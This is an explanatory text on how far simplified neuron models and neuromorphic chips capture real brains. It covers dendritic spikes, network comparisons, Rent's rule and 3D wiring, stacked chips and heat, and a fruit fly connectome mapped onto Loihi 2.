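The voltage v peaks when its slope is zero, at t = (20/3) × ln 4 ≈ 9.2 milliseconds, where it is about 0.157 of g₀. It gets no closer to g₀ because the input fades faster than the membrane can respond. For v to reach 7 millivolts, g₀ has to be about 44.4 millivolts, which takes 44.4/0.275 ≈ 162 contacts at once.

The timing of inputs affects whether this model cell fires. If the 162 contacts are activated in two volleys of 81, 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at about 5.3 millivolts and the cell does not fire. Continuous input is more effective because v then settles at the average value of g. Just over five contact activations per millisecond bring v to the threshold. A cell with 1,000 contacts would reach that rate if each was active about five times a second.

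### Why it matters where an input arrives

In the model above, 80 contacts active at once raise v to about 3.5 millivolts, half the threshold. Their location on the cell makes no difference because the equations contain only their total input.

Suppose an imaginary cell has branches and one extra rule. If 20 or more contacts on the same branch are active together, the branch produces a local spike that counts as another 30 contacts. When the 80 active contacts are spread over 20 branches, four on each, the total remains 80 and the cell stays silent. When they are on four branches, 20 on each, the total is 80 + 4 × 30 = 200, which is more than 162, so the cell fires.

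In many cortical neurons, NMDA receptors have this kind of effect. These are ion channels at excitatory synapses that pass much current only when the neurotransmitter glutamate is present and the local voltage is raised. Near the resting potential, a magnesium ion plugs the pore. Activity at neighbouring synapses can raise the voltage enough to drive the magnesium out. Current then flows in, which raises the voltage further and unplugs more channels. The resulting "NMDA spike" can stay on one branch and last for tens of milliseconds.

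Clustering can also weaken inputs. As neighbouring synapses bring a branch's voltage closer to the reversal potential, each further synapse adds less current. In a branch without NMDA receptors or other amplifying channels, scattered inputs tend to have more effect than clustered ones. The position of an inhibitory synapse also matters, because one between a branch and the cell body can block that branch without blocking the others.

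Some dendrites can help a neuron fire when either of two inputs is active but not when both are, which no integrate-and-fire neuron with fixed weights can do. For an integrate-and-fire neuron to respond to either input alone, each must reach the threshold θ. Together they then contribute at least 2θ, so the neuron also fires when both are active. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) describes dendritic calcium spikes that are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when it is stronger. A dendrite with such spikes could respond strongly to one input and weakly to two.

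How much this matters in a working brain depends on how often dendritic branches act alone. According to Makarov and colleagues, early work on brain slices and computer models suggested that branches often do, but recent recordings from living animals suggest that isolated dendritic events are much rarer than expected. In a modelling study they discuss, pyramidal neurons had substantially fewer independent units than branches, and the number of units changed with the cell's inputs. If most dendritic events involve large parts of the cell, a model with a few compartments might capture most of what a point neuron leaves out.

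### Measuring the complexity of one neuron

Another way to measure the loss is to find how large an artificial neural network must be to predict a neuron's output from its inputs. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, began with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input.

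They then tried to fit networks to a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, with dendrites that can produce their own spikes. Fully connected networks failed to give a good fit, however wide or deep the team made them. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at each moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. The final 2021 version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives a range of five to eight layers. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a fully connected network with one hidden layer was enough. Most of the extra depth was therefore needed to reproduce the effects of these receptors, which make the position of inputs important.

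The target was itself a model, so the number of layers measures the complexity of its equations, not of a living cell. A real cell may be simpler if those equations give NMDA receptors too much influence, or more complex if they leave out processes that affect its firing. The model also spread its synapses evenly over the dendrites, whereas a real cell's inputs may be grouped.

The measure of success was also generous, because the cell's long silences inflate it, as they did the voltage agreement for the rat neuron. The seven-layer network scored 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score is the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. If the cell fires once a second, a model that wrongly predicts spikes in only 0.2% of the silent milliseconds adds about two false spikes for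 every real one.

The number of layers also depends on the type of network. A convolutional network carries no memory from one moment to the next, so it has to reconstruct the neuron's present state from a long stretch of past input. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was why the earlier network needed about 10 million adjustable parameters. Their model, the ELM neuron, keeps a running state as a cell does.

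The most compact form of the ELM neuron adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite. A small neural network combines these sums with the neuron's current memory, a set of numbers that each fade at their own rate, and updates the memory. A weighted sum of the memory then gives the probability of a spike. Versions of the ELM neuron with 8,104 and 5,329 parameters both crossed the 0.991 mark for the same pyramidal-cell model.

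This makes the cell look far less complex than a network of five to eight layers would suggest, but it is still much more complex than a point neuron. An accurate fit needed 10 to 20 memory values, where the integrate-and-fire neuron in the example has two, v and g. It also had to combine the inputs in a strongly nonlinear way. The economical version did worse when the team ignored which inputs were neighbours on the dendrite. An integrate-and-fire neuron with the same 1,278 inputs would store 1,278 weights and a few constants, so the ELM neuron needs about six times as many numbers.

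The ELM neuron does not model individual ion channels, and its designers say it cannot explain how the cell works the way a biophysical model can.

*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tested whether networks with a fixed number of parameters do better with more neurons or with more complex ones. One task was to add two spoken digits, received as spikes, and another was to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. On both tasks, networks of very simple neurons and networks with very few neurons did worse than those in between. When the number of parameters for the text task was quadrupled, the best design moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

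Spieler, Martius and Levina explain the trade-off between more complex neurons and more neurons by modelling each neuron as a noisy channel. Extra parameters reduce a neuron's noise only down to a floor, and extra neurons increasingly repeat what the others already signal, so putting everything into either one brings diminishing returns. The best balance between the two was more sharply defined when the units sent all-or-nothing spikes, which suggests that this balance matters for neuromorphic chips as well.

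Wiring can make up for some of what simple neurons lack. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026), networks recognised spoken digits better when each neuron received neighbouring sound frequencies than when it received random ones. This advantage shrank as the neurons gained memory values and disappeared in the most complex neurons. On a gesture-recognition task, it shrank considerably but didn't disappear.

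If a chip only has to perform a task, its designer can compensate for simple neurons by adding more of them or wiring them better. However, some of the computation that happens inside a single cell in the brain is then spread across the chip's network, so deleting one neuron from the chip may not have the same effect as killing one in the brain.

### Does the loss show up in a network?

Errors in simplified models of single cells might cancel out when thousands of cells act together. The most direct test is to build the same network twice, once with detailed neurons and once with point neurons.

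In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a detailed and a simplified network model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons of 17 types. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections. In the detailed network, about 52,000 neurons at the centre have branching dendrites, and simple integrate-and-fire neurons surround them to avoid edge effects. In the simplified network, every neuron is a generalized integrate-and-fire point neuron.

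*Brain Modeling ToolKit* (Dai, Gratiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a detailed network and a point network, both tuned on half a second of grey screen and half a second of moving stripes. It reports that both then produced firing rates similar to those in recordings from mice, across cell types and layers. Direction selectivity, the preference of cells for one direction of movement, was also similar. Simulating one second of activity took slightly over an hour on 384 processor cores for the detailed network and about three minutes on a single core for the point network, so the detailed network used more than 7,000 times as much processor time.

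A network of point neurons cannot directly produce the electrical signal that an electrode records outside the cells. That signal depends on where current enters and leaves each dendrite, and in a point neuron both happen at the same place.

However, this comparison reveals little about dendritic spikes, because neither network has them. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* specifies that the detailed neurons have Hodgkin–Huxley channels only at the cell body and that their dendrites are passive. The two networks could therefore agree even if dendritic spikes are essential to a real visual cortex.

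Tuning also weakens the evidence, as it did in the lobster experiments. Dai and colleagues built three versions of a smaller, 12,500-neuron network. One used detailed cells, one used point neurons, and one replaced the individual neurons with equations for two populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory. After they adjusted the parameters, all three versions oscillated at about 20 cycles a second.

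An earlier Allen Institute study found clearer differences. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (2018) describes a 45,000-neuron model of one layer of the mouse's visual cortex, with 10,000 detailed cells at its core. The team replaced the detailed cells with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, kept every connection, and retuned the synapses by the same procedure. They tried two kinds of synapse, one that took full effect instantly and one whose current rose and faded.

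| Measure | Detailed neurons | Integrate-and-fire neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average firing rates | close to recordings | similar |
| Effect of wiring on orientation tuning | strong | strong |
| Cells silent without a stimulus | half or fewer | about three-quarters |
| Rhythm near 20 cycles a second | present | largely absent with instant synapses, 10–20 with gradual ones |
| Share of excitatory input direct from the thalamus | 41% | 53% with instant synapses, 68% with gradual ones |

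The last row shows the most serious failure. In mice, about 36% of the excitatory current into these cells comes directly from the thalamus. Most of the rest comes from other cells in the cortex, which amplify the thalamic signal. The detailed network amplified it about 2.4 times (1/0.41), close to the 2.8 times (1/0.36) measured in mice. The integrate-and-fire network with gradual synapses amplified it only 1.5 times, although its average firing rates were about right.

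The two networks therefore reached similar firing rates with different balances of input. Silencing the cortical connections could expose this difference, because the excitatory cells would lose roughly 59% of their excitatory current in the detailed network but only 32% in the integrate-and-fire network. The Allen Institute team does not conclude that integrate-and-fire neurons cannot achieve the right balance, since a different tuning procedure might have found it. The team also thinks point neurons are probably enough to reproduce the major qualitative features of cortical networks.

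In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016) simplified a more demanding model. It was the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of 31,346 neurons from the rat's cortex, with NMDA receptors at its excitatory synapses. To turn the cells into points, the team first moved every synapse to the cell body. This step alone made inhibition too strong in many cells, and on average fewer than half of the excitatory cells' spikes matched those in the original model.

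The team corrected this by weakening and smoothing each input as travel along the dendrite would have. For the most distant synapses, the correction cut the signal by more than 90% and spread it over as much as 35 milliseconds. The team then fitted a generalized integrate-and-fire model to each cell. About a fifth of the fits failed, and the team replaced those with successful models from the same cell class.

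The simplified network still switched from irregular to synchronised firing as calcium outside the cells rose, and at almost the same concentration as the original. In a simulation of a single whisker moving, individual cells mostly responded with the right timing. But the peak response to direct stimulation was about 25% weaker at the centre of the network than in the original, and much less of it spread to the edges. The similarity in activity between groups of cells also fell off over a shorter distance, 176 micrometres instead of 284.

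Rössert and colleagues tuned their corrections to one level of background activity, and when they lowered the cells' background drive, the simplified network was more active than the original. They acknowledge that the method cannot capture nonlinear computation within individual dendrites. It gives each synapse a fixed correction, but the effect of an NMDA receptor depends on the current activity of neighbouring synapses. They could not tell whether the simplified network's weaker correlations came from point neurons in general or from their particular method.

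### Chips with dendrites

Hardware can restore the branches that simplified neuron models leave out. On BrainScaleS-2, users can link several neuron circuits so that each one acts as a section of the same cell. Jakob Kaiser and colleagues at Heidelberg linked circuits this way in *Emulating Dendritic Computing Paradigms on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) to build cells of three shapes. In one, signals faded as they passed between sections, as they do in a passive dendrite. In another, a branch detected inputs that arrived close together in place and time.

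The remaining cell reproduced a behaviour of layer 5 pyramidal neurons. In these cells, a spike at the cell body travels back into the dendrites. If it coincides with input to the farthest branches, the two together trigger a long calcium spike there, and the cell fires a burst. Makarov and colleagues discuss this as a way for a neuron to combine sensory signals, which typically arrive near the cell body, with context from other brain areas, which typically arrives on the far branches. An integrate-and-fire neuron would only add the two inputs.

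As on the older wafer, linking circuits leaves fewer neurons. If each cell has four sections, a chip has room for only 128.

Other groups build dendrites from memristors. In *Power-efficient neural network with artificial dendrites* (2020), Xinyi Li, Jianshi Tang and colleagues combined memristor synapses, dendrites and cell bodies in a small network that recognised digits. They estimated, partly by simulation, that the design would use 70 times less power than a typical specialised chip. DenRAM, which Simone D'Agostino, Filippo Moro and colleagues described in 2024, uses resistive memory to delay inputs by different amounts, so that spikes sent at different times reach the neuron together. Simulated larger versions were more accurate than recurrent networks with the same number of parameters. Boahen has also proposed a chip whose dendrites respond to the order in which inputs arrive.

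Delays and smoothing can help even without dendritic spikes. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes an integrate-and-fire neuron that receives several contacts from each input cell and filters each contact as a dendrite would. With a simple learning rule, the neuron could fire at precise times in response to particular input patterns.

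These circuits reproduce effects of dendrites, and some improve performance on a task. None of the three hardware studies fitted a circuit to a recorded neuron and then compared the circuit's spikes with the neuron's response to new inputs on its dendrites. This test would be harder than the earlier one on the rat's hippocampal neuron, which used current injected only at the cell body.

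## Does the brain's three-dimensional wiring matter, and can a flat chip replace it?

Dendrites can only combine inputs that reach the right branch at the right time. In the brain, this depends on axons that run in all three dimensions. According to O’Reilly's *Event-Based Neuromorphic Systems*, a cubic millimetre of the cortex's grey matter contains about 100,000 neurons and 4 kilometres of wiring, or about 4 centimetres per neuron. An ordinary chip has a single sheet of transistors, with perhaps a dozen layers of metal wire above it.

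The layout of solid tissue affects which cells connect, how long signals take to travel between them, and which cells lie side by side. An engineer can copy the connections to a chip by storing them as a list, and can program the delays as numbers, but physical closeness is usually lost. Neighbouring cells in a brain share chemicals and electric fields, but two neurons that touched in the tissue may end up on different chips, with only spikes passing between them. Closeness also limits how tissue can rewire itself, because an axon can only form a new synapse on a dendrite within its reach. For a chip to rewire in the same way, its designer has to add the cells' positions as data.

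### Why wiring outgrows the space for it

Copying the connections sounds like the easy part, but in a large network they run out of room. Engineers describe the problem with Rent's rule, which E. F. Rent of IBM noticed in computer circuits in the 1960s:

T = kN^p

Rent's rule is T = kN^p, where T is the number of connections that leave a block of the network, N is the number of units inside the block, k is the average number of connections per unit, and p is the Rent exponent. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, present the rule as a principle that brains and chips share. A high exponent means that units connect to many others outside their own neighbourhood.

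Outgoing connections have to cross the block's boundary. If the units are evenly spaced, a flat square with L units along each side contains N = L² units, and its perimeter grows in proportion to L, or N^(1/2). A solid cube contains N = L³ units, and its surface grows in proportion to L², or N^(2/3). So if p is above 1/2 on a flat chip, or above 2/3 in a solid block, more connections have to cross each stretch of boundary as the block grows.

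Suppose p is 0.75. A block with 100 times as many units then has 100^0.75 ≈ 32 times as many outgoing connections. The edge of a flat block is only 10 times as long, so connections must cross it 3.2 times as densely. The surface of a solid block is 22 times as large, so the density rises only by a factor of 1.5.

The value of k matters too. With the same exponent, a block of 10,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each has a million connections leaving it. If the neurons form a flat square, 2,500 connections cross each neuron-width of the edge, compared with about 360 for each neuron-sized patch of surface if they form a cube. Both layouts need fewer separate wires than connections, because axons branch and one axon can serve many connections outside the block.

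In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) tested whether nervous systems follow the rule. They repeatedly split each network into parts, cutting as few connections as possible, and counted the connections that crossed the cuts. This gives the network's own exponent, which doesn't depend on its physical layout. To get a physical exponent, they placed 5,000 boxes of random size over the network's real layout and counted the connections that crossed each box's walls. For networks like these, the physical exponent should in theory be at least as high as the network's own, and the closer the two are, the more economical the layout.

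| Network | Units | Network exponent | Physical exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer circuit | 440 gates | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Nematode worm | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Human brain, conventional MRI | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Human brain, diffusion imaging | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The network exponents have error margins of 0.04 to 0.07, so we can't use them to distinguish the worm, the human brain and the circuit. But a similar exponent doesn't make a circuit's wiring brain-like. A logic gate typically connects to a handful of others and a cortical neuron to thousands, a difference that affects k but not the exponent. The human figures also describe connections between brain regions, not between neurons. The conventional MRI network links regions whose grey-matter volumes vary together across 259 volunteers, and doesn't trace nerve fibres. An exponent of 0.75 is therefore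 only a reasonable guess for a human-sized network of neurons.

Bassett and colleagues also rewired the networks on a computer to make the connections as short as possible. This cut the average connection length in the diffusion-imaging network by about half, but it also lowered the network exponent from 0.78 to 0.57. At that exponent, the surface of a solid block grows at least as fast as the number of connections that must cross it. They conclude that evolution favored more complex connections even though they need more wire. Their argument relies partly on an analogy with computer circuits, where higher exponents go with greater logical capacity, and they didn't test what a brain would lose with simpler wiring.

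More complex wiring takes up more volume in the brain. Earlier studies cited by Bassett and colleagues found that, across mammals, the volume of white matter, which consists mostly of long-range axons, grows as roughly the 1.23 power of grey matter volume. A brain with 100 times as much grey matter would therefore have nearly 300 times as much white matter.

### Sharing wires instead of adding them

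A chip can use far fewer wires than a brain because its wires are so much faster. A digital link can carry many millions of messages a second, while a neuron might fire ten times a second, so one link can carry the signals of a great many axons. Address-event communication, the silicon retina's method of sending spikes as numbers, relies on this difference in speed.

*Multi-Casting Mesh AER*, by Zamarreño-Ramos, Linares-Barranco and colleagues, gives 100 million events a second as an upper limit for most links reported by then. A link at this limit could serve 10 million neurons firing at 10 spikes a second.

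This assumes that each spike crosses the link only once. In the simplest design, a lookup table repeats the event for every target cell. If each neuron has 1,000 targets, the same link serves only 10,000 neurons. Some designs also repeat an event to represent a stronger connection. In an example from Zamarreño-Ramos and colleagues, a neuron has 121 targets and connection strengths of up to 32, so each spike takes 3,872 repetitions. At 10 spikes a second, the link could then serve about 2,600 neurons.

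Designers therefore send one copy of a message to a whole group of targets and let local circuits spread it. Each core of IBM's TrueNorth, a million-neuron chip from 2014, has a grid of 256 input lines crossing 256 neurons, with a switch at each crossing that determines whether the line reaches that neuron. One message can reach 256 neurons, but no neuron can have more than 256 inputs, about a fifth of the human average in the earlier table. A programmer can split a cell with more inputs across several chip neurons and combine their outputs. But each of those neurons has its own threshold, so the combination doesn't behave like one cell adding up all its inputs.

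Large machines also spread the traffic over many links. Zamarreño-Ramos and colleagues tested a flat grid of modules, each of which passes events to its four neighbours. A grid of 10 by 10 modules has 360 links. If each event follows one route that crosses five links, the grid can carry 360/5 = 72 times as many events as a single link.

The limit on wiring then becomes a limit on traffic. If most connections are local, events still need only about five hops in a larger grid, and capacity grows with the number of modules. But if the average number of hops grows in proportion to the grid's width, a grid with 100 times as many modules has only about 10 times the capacity. Similarly, a flat block's edge grows only 10-fold when its area grows 100-fold.

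Shared wires also use more energy per spike. Picking out one of 10 million neurons takes a 24-bit address, whereas an axon carries a single pulse. On one 28-nanometre test chip, delivering a 26-bit event to the next chip takes 11 picojoules. If every spike made ten such transfers, 86 billion neurons firing 10 times a second would use about 95 watts on delivery alone, compared with about 20 watts for a whole human brain.

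### Programmed delays and unwanted ones

In tissue, a signal's delay depends on the axon's length and conduction speed. Thin axons without myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction, carry spikes at around half a metre a second, so a spike takes about 20 milliseconds to travel a centimetre. A delay of that size can determine whether a cell fires, as it did for the model fly neuron in the previous section.

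Electrical signals cross a chip almost instantly by comparison, so designers have to add such delays. TrueNorth labels each spike with a delay of 1 to 15 time steps, normally a millisecond each, and the receiving core holds the spike until the delay has passed. Each neuron sends to only one input line, so all its targets receive the spike at the same moment. In a branching axon, a spike usually reaches nearby targets before distant ones. Some other chips can store a separate delay for each synapse, which takes more memory.

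Congestion on shared wires adds delays that nobody programmed. For spikes that arrive at random times, Zamarreño-Ramos and colleagues calculate the average delay as 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of events a link can send per second and λ is the number that arrive per second. On a link with a capacity of 100 million events a second, the delay is 20 nanoseconds at half load and 1 microsecond at 99% load. Both delays are negligible on a chip that runs in real time, but on the accelerated circuits of BrainScaleS-2, a microsecond corresponds to about a millisecond in the brain.

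Neurons often fire together. If a million of the 10 million neurons on a full-speed link spike at once, the last spike is delayed by 10 milliseconds. Congestion is therefore worst during synchronised activity, when small differences in timing can matter a lot.

In *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021), Primavera and Shainline argue that brain-scale machines should avoid shared wires. They propose a dedicated optical path for every connection, with a light source at each neuron and a detector at each synapse. In one version, superconducting detectors respond to single photons, but they assume that removing each watt of heat from the cold circuits takes 1,000 watts of refrigeration power. The design would remove the congestion caused by shared wires, but engineers could change few of the connections after manufacturing.

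Optical paths can also run through a solid. Moughames, Porte and colleagues (2020), in *Three dimensional waveguide-interconnects for scalable integration of photonic neural networks*, used a laser to print tiny light guides in plastic. Their largest structure had 225 inputs and 529 outputs on a base less than half a millimetre wide, and each input branched to 81 outputs. The area of a flat interconnect grows with the square of the number of channels, while the base area of this structure grows only linearly.

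The structure contained no neurons, and much of the light was lost. In the couplers with 81 branches, only about 9% of the light reached the outputs, and a third of that came out of the central output. The printing process also fixed the strength of each connection.

### Stacked chips and the heat limit

Manufacturers already build electronics in three dimensions. Commercial flash memory has more than 100 layers of cells on one chip. SciTechDaily reports that a Stanford-led team has made a 3D chip in a commercial foundry, with dense vertical wiring between its memory and processing units. In tests and simulations, it performed roughly ten times as well as flat chips.

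Stacking shortens the wires but makes heat harder to remove. In *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, Boahen (2022) calculates how both effects change with size. He assumes that wires fill most of the space, that sending signals along them uses most of the energy, and that a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels. Under these assumptions, a network of 256 nodes with 80 connections each needs 102,400 units of wire in a flat layout and about 28,300 in a cube, so the flat version uses 3.6 times as much energy.

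The advantage of three-dimensional wiring grows with the size of the network. In Boahen's analysis, each unit gains connections as the network grows, so total wire increases faster than the number of units. With 100 times as many units, a flat network needs 10,000 times as much wire, while a three-dimensional one needs 1,000 times as much. On a flat chip, shared wires are more efficient than dedicated ones above about 200,000 units. Dedicated wires in a three-dimensional chip would use less energy than shared wires on a flat chip.

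If the same fraction of units signal, the larger solid network produces 1,000 times as much heat. But its volume is also 1,000 times larger, so its surface is only 100 times larger. To avoid getting hotter, it has to reduce the fraction of units that signal to a tenth of its original value. Each layer has 10 times as many units, so the number of active units per layer stays the same. If 50 units could signal in a layer of 1,000, only 50 could signal in a layer of 10,000. A flat chip doesn't have this limit because its surface grows as fast as its heat.

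Boahen applies the same reasoning to the brain, explaining in Stanford Medicine's *Mind in the machine* that it would overheat if most of its neurons signalled constantly. However, his scaling argument assumes that heat leaves only through the outer surface. Blood removes heat from inside the brain, and engineers have experimented with pumping liquid through channels in stacked chips. Internal cooling would loosen the limit, although the channels would take up space that wires could use.

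### Using the order of spikes

If only a few units can signal, each signal has to carry more information. Boahen proposes using the order in which the spikes arrive. Five spikes from a layer of 1,000 units can come from about 8 trillion groups of five. A receiver that also detects their order can distinguish 120 times as many messages, since five spikes can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 orders.

The receiver in this scheme is a short stretch of dendrite. In Boahen's computer model, the synapses sit on spines, small bumps on the dendrite's surface. An input can switch its part of the dendrite into a plateau, a raised voltage that lasts for a while, if the neighbouring part is already in that state. The plateau advances along the dendrite from its tip when spikes arrive at one spine after another, 3 micrometres and 7 milliseconds apart, but not when they arrive in the wrong order.

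It is unclear whether real dendrites do this. To get such sharp selectivity, Boahen had to give his model dendrite almost four times the sodium channel density of an earlier model that reproduced measurements from thin dendrites. He points out that this density is well within the physiological range, since the start of an axon has about 20 times more. This shows that a dendrite could work this way, but it isn't evidence that any does. Isolated dendritic events also appear to be rare in living animals, which is another reason for doubt. The engineering proposal could still succeed even if brains don't use the method.

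The artificial version is a transistor with several gates along a layer of ferroelectric material, whose electrical polarisation stays switched after a voltage pulse. Boahen originally proposed that a device 1.5 micrometres long with five gates could stand in for 15 micrometres of dendrite with five synapses (StatNano, 2022).

Boahen, the device engineer H.-S. Philip Wong and two graduate students had built a "nanodendrite" by late 2023, according to Stanford University's *Kwabena Boahen and H.-S. Philip Wong's nanodendrite* (2023). Stanford's project page, *Dendrite-Inspired Multi-Gate FeFET for Spatiotemporal Sequence Discrimination in 3D Neuromorphic Systems*, reports a hundredfold signal margin for telling pulse sequences apart. The team used an unmodified 28-nanometre manufacturing process, which should make the device easier to produce.

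In 2023, Wong still listed stacking the devices as an unanswered question, and Boahen expected a working chip to take about a decade. The argument for sparse signalling depends on the heat inside a solid chip, so tests of single devices can't confirm it.

Other groups have since built related devices. *Dendritic Computing with Multigate Ferroelectric Field-Effect Transistors* (2025) reports that simulated networks with artificial dendrites, calibrated on measurements of real devices, outperformed networks without dendrites that had about 17 times as many adjustable weights. This supports using artificial dendrites to save components, but it doesn't test whether a stack of them would stay cool.

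Zhao, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Situ Spatial-Temporal Sequence Detector for Neuromorphic Vision Sensor*, detect sequences with the layout of stacked flash memory, in which transistors form long strings that carry current only if every transistor is on. The team stores an expected sequence along a string and applies incoming pulses to its transistors in turn, so current flows only if the pulses match in both value and order. They estimate that this would use less than a millionth of the energy a conventional processor uses. Their physical test used a string of five transistors that stored two time steps. The layout's advantage is that manufacturers already know how to stack it.

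### Copying a brain's wiring into stacked memory

Most cells in a memory chip are idle at any moment, so memory is easier to stack than processors. In 2021, engineers at Harvard University and Samsung proposed using stacked memory to hold the wiring of a real brain. They would "copy" the wiring by recording from living neurons to find which ones connect and how strongly. They would then "paste" it by storing each connection's strength in a memory cell, and link the memory to a chip of silicon neurons.

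The copying step uses neurons grown on a chip with 4,096 tiny electrodes. A current through an electrode makes the nearby membrane leaky, so the electrode can detect small voltage changes inside the cell as well as spikes. If a small change in one cell regularly follows a spike in another, a synapse probably connects them, and the size of the change indicates the synapse's strength.

The chip recorded such signals from rat neurons at 1,728 electrodes in 19 minutes, and the team identified 304 connections. Using spikes alone, the team would have found only 63, because a weak or inhibitory synapse often doesn't make the next cell fire. By 2025, the Harvard group had used a newer electrode design to find more than 70,000 likely connections among about 2,000 rat neurons.

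The pasting step looks feasible in theory. A network of 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each needs 100 trillion memory cells. If each cell is 30 nanometres wide, a single layer would cover a square 30 centimetres on a side. Stacking the cells in 128 layers would shrink each side to 26 millimetres.

However, this calculation assumes that the engineers already know which neurons connect. The team also suggested skipping the analysis needed to work that out, and playing the recordings directly into a grid of memory cells that strengthen when one signal closely follows another. The grid would then learn the connections, but it would need a cell for every possible pair of neurons. For a network with as many neurons as the human brain, the grid would cover a square 260 metres on a side, even with 128 layers. The team considered this method feasible for about 10 million neurons.

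Recording is the harder part of the plan. The rat neurons had grown into a random network on a flat surface, but recording from neurons deep inside a brain would require electrodes that reach into the tissue. The team chose the mouse's retina and parts of its smell system as the first targets. Electron microscopy can already map solid tissue, and researchers have put a whole fly connectome into chip memory, but microscope images don't directly measure how strong each synapse is.

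Recordings also show how long signals take to travel between cells, so the plan could preserve delays as well as connections, but not the effects of physical closeness. The copy would capture the wiring at one moment, though the wiring changes with experience. The engineers acknowledge that it would also reduce the complex chemistry of each synapse to a single strength.

### Do solid networks behave differently?

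If a three-dimensional network behaves differently from a flat one only because of its connections and their delays, a flat chip that stores both should behave like the three-dimensional network. Cultured neurons provide some evidence that the two kinds of network behave differently. Researchers usually grow neurons in a single layer, but when they grow them on glass beads that settle into several layers, the cultures have different patterns of spikes and bursts.

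In *Modeling the three-dimensional connectivity of in vitro cortical ensembles*, Callegari, Brofiga and Massobrio simulated three-dimensional cultures of cortical neurons using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each layer had 1,091 neurons, a fifth of them inhibitory, and the layers were 50 micrometres apart. Connections between more distant neurons were less likely and weaker, and spikes travelled at half a metre a second. The team compared single layers with stacks of two to six layers, measuring only the bottom layer of each stack because electrodes beneath a real culture record only from there.

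| Average | Single layer | Bottom layer of a stack |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second, per neuron | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Bursts per minute, per neuron | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Length of a neuron's bursts | 960 ms | 871 ms |
| Length of bursts across the network | 4.0 s | 3.6 s |

The firing rate fell significantly only once the stack had four layers, and further layers made little difference.

The simulation did not include electric fields or chemicals spreading between cells, so neither can explain the drop in activity. A flat chip could reproduce the same drop by storing the same connections, along with their strengths and delays.

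It is harder to tell whether the connections alone are responsible. Stacking the layers added neurons and connections, and many of the new connections were weaker and slower than those between close neighbours. The delays probably contributed little, because a spike travelling at half a metre a second crosses the height of a four-layer stack in only 0.3 milliseconds, while the model neurons' membranes had a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A simple check would be to run the same stack with identical connections and strengths, once with the original delays and once with equal ones.

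The pattern of connections matters. When Callegari and colleagues created hubs by giving a few neurons in every layer far more connections than the rest, the differences between flat and stacked networks were no longer significant. So a third dimension doesn't reduce activity in every network.

The basic stacked model was a poor fit for recordings from five solid cultures. Versions in which only a third of each layer's neurons connected to other layers came closer to the recorded firing and bursting rates, but their bursts still lasted too long. Callegari and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model has no short-term plasticity and no ion channels that promote bursting.

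Solid and flat cultures also differ in ways that the model leaves out. For example, neurons on a flat surface develop flattened cell bodies and have different chemical surroundings. If either difference changes how real neurons fire, researchers using a model that adjusts only the wiring could wrongly attribute the change to the connections.

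## What has been preserved when nervous systems were put on chips?

Engineers have put models of a fly's brain, a worm's nervous system and a patch of mammalian cortex on neuromorphic chips. Each model already existed in ordinary software. Comparing the chip with the software shows what rounding, memory limits and timing have changed, but only a comparison with the animal shows whether the model was accurate to begin with. Most of the accuracy figures from these projects compare the chip only with the software, and a chip can match its software perfectly and still behave nothing like the animal.

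### Fitting a fly's brain onto twelve chips

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Sandia National Laboratories put a whole fruit fly connectome on Intel's chips. The connectome, called FlyWire, was mapped from electron microscope images of one adult fly's brain and has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Many pairs of neurons are joined by more than one synapse, so the model merges the synapses into about 15 million connections, each weighted in proportion to the number of synapses it contains. The model's neurons are the leaky integrate-and-fire cells from the earlier example.

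In principle, one Loihi 2 chip has room for all of this, but the uneven wiring made it hard to fit. Most neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives input from 10,356 others. Loihi 2 splits its memory among small cores, each with 128 kilobytes for synapses, and a core has to store the connections its own neurons receive. Some of the fly's neurons have more inputs than any core can hold.

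A core stores its synapses as numbered lists. Each incoming spike message carries a list number, and that list specifies which local neurons to adjust and how much to add to each. The team first gave every sending neuron its own list on each core where it had targets. One message could then reach all the targets on a core, which kept traffic low, but the cores still had to store every connection. The team had to cut the neurons with the most inputs down to 4,096 each, and the network filled 20 chips.

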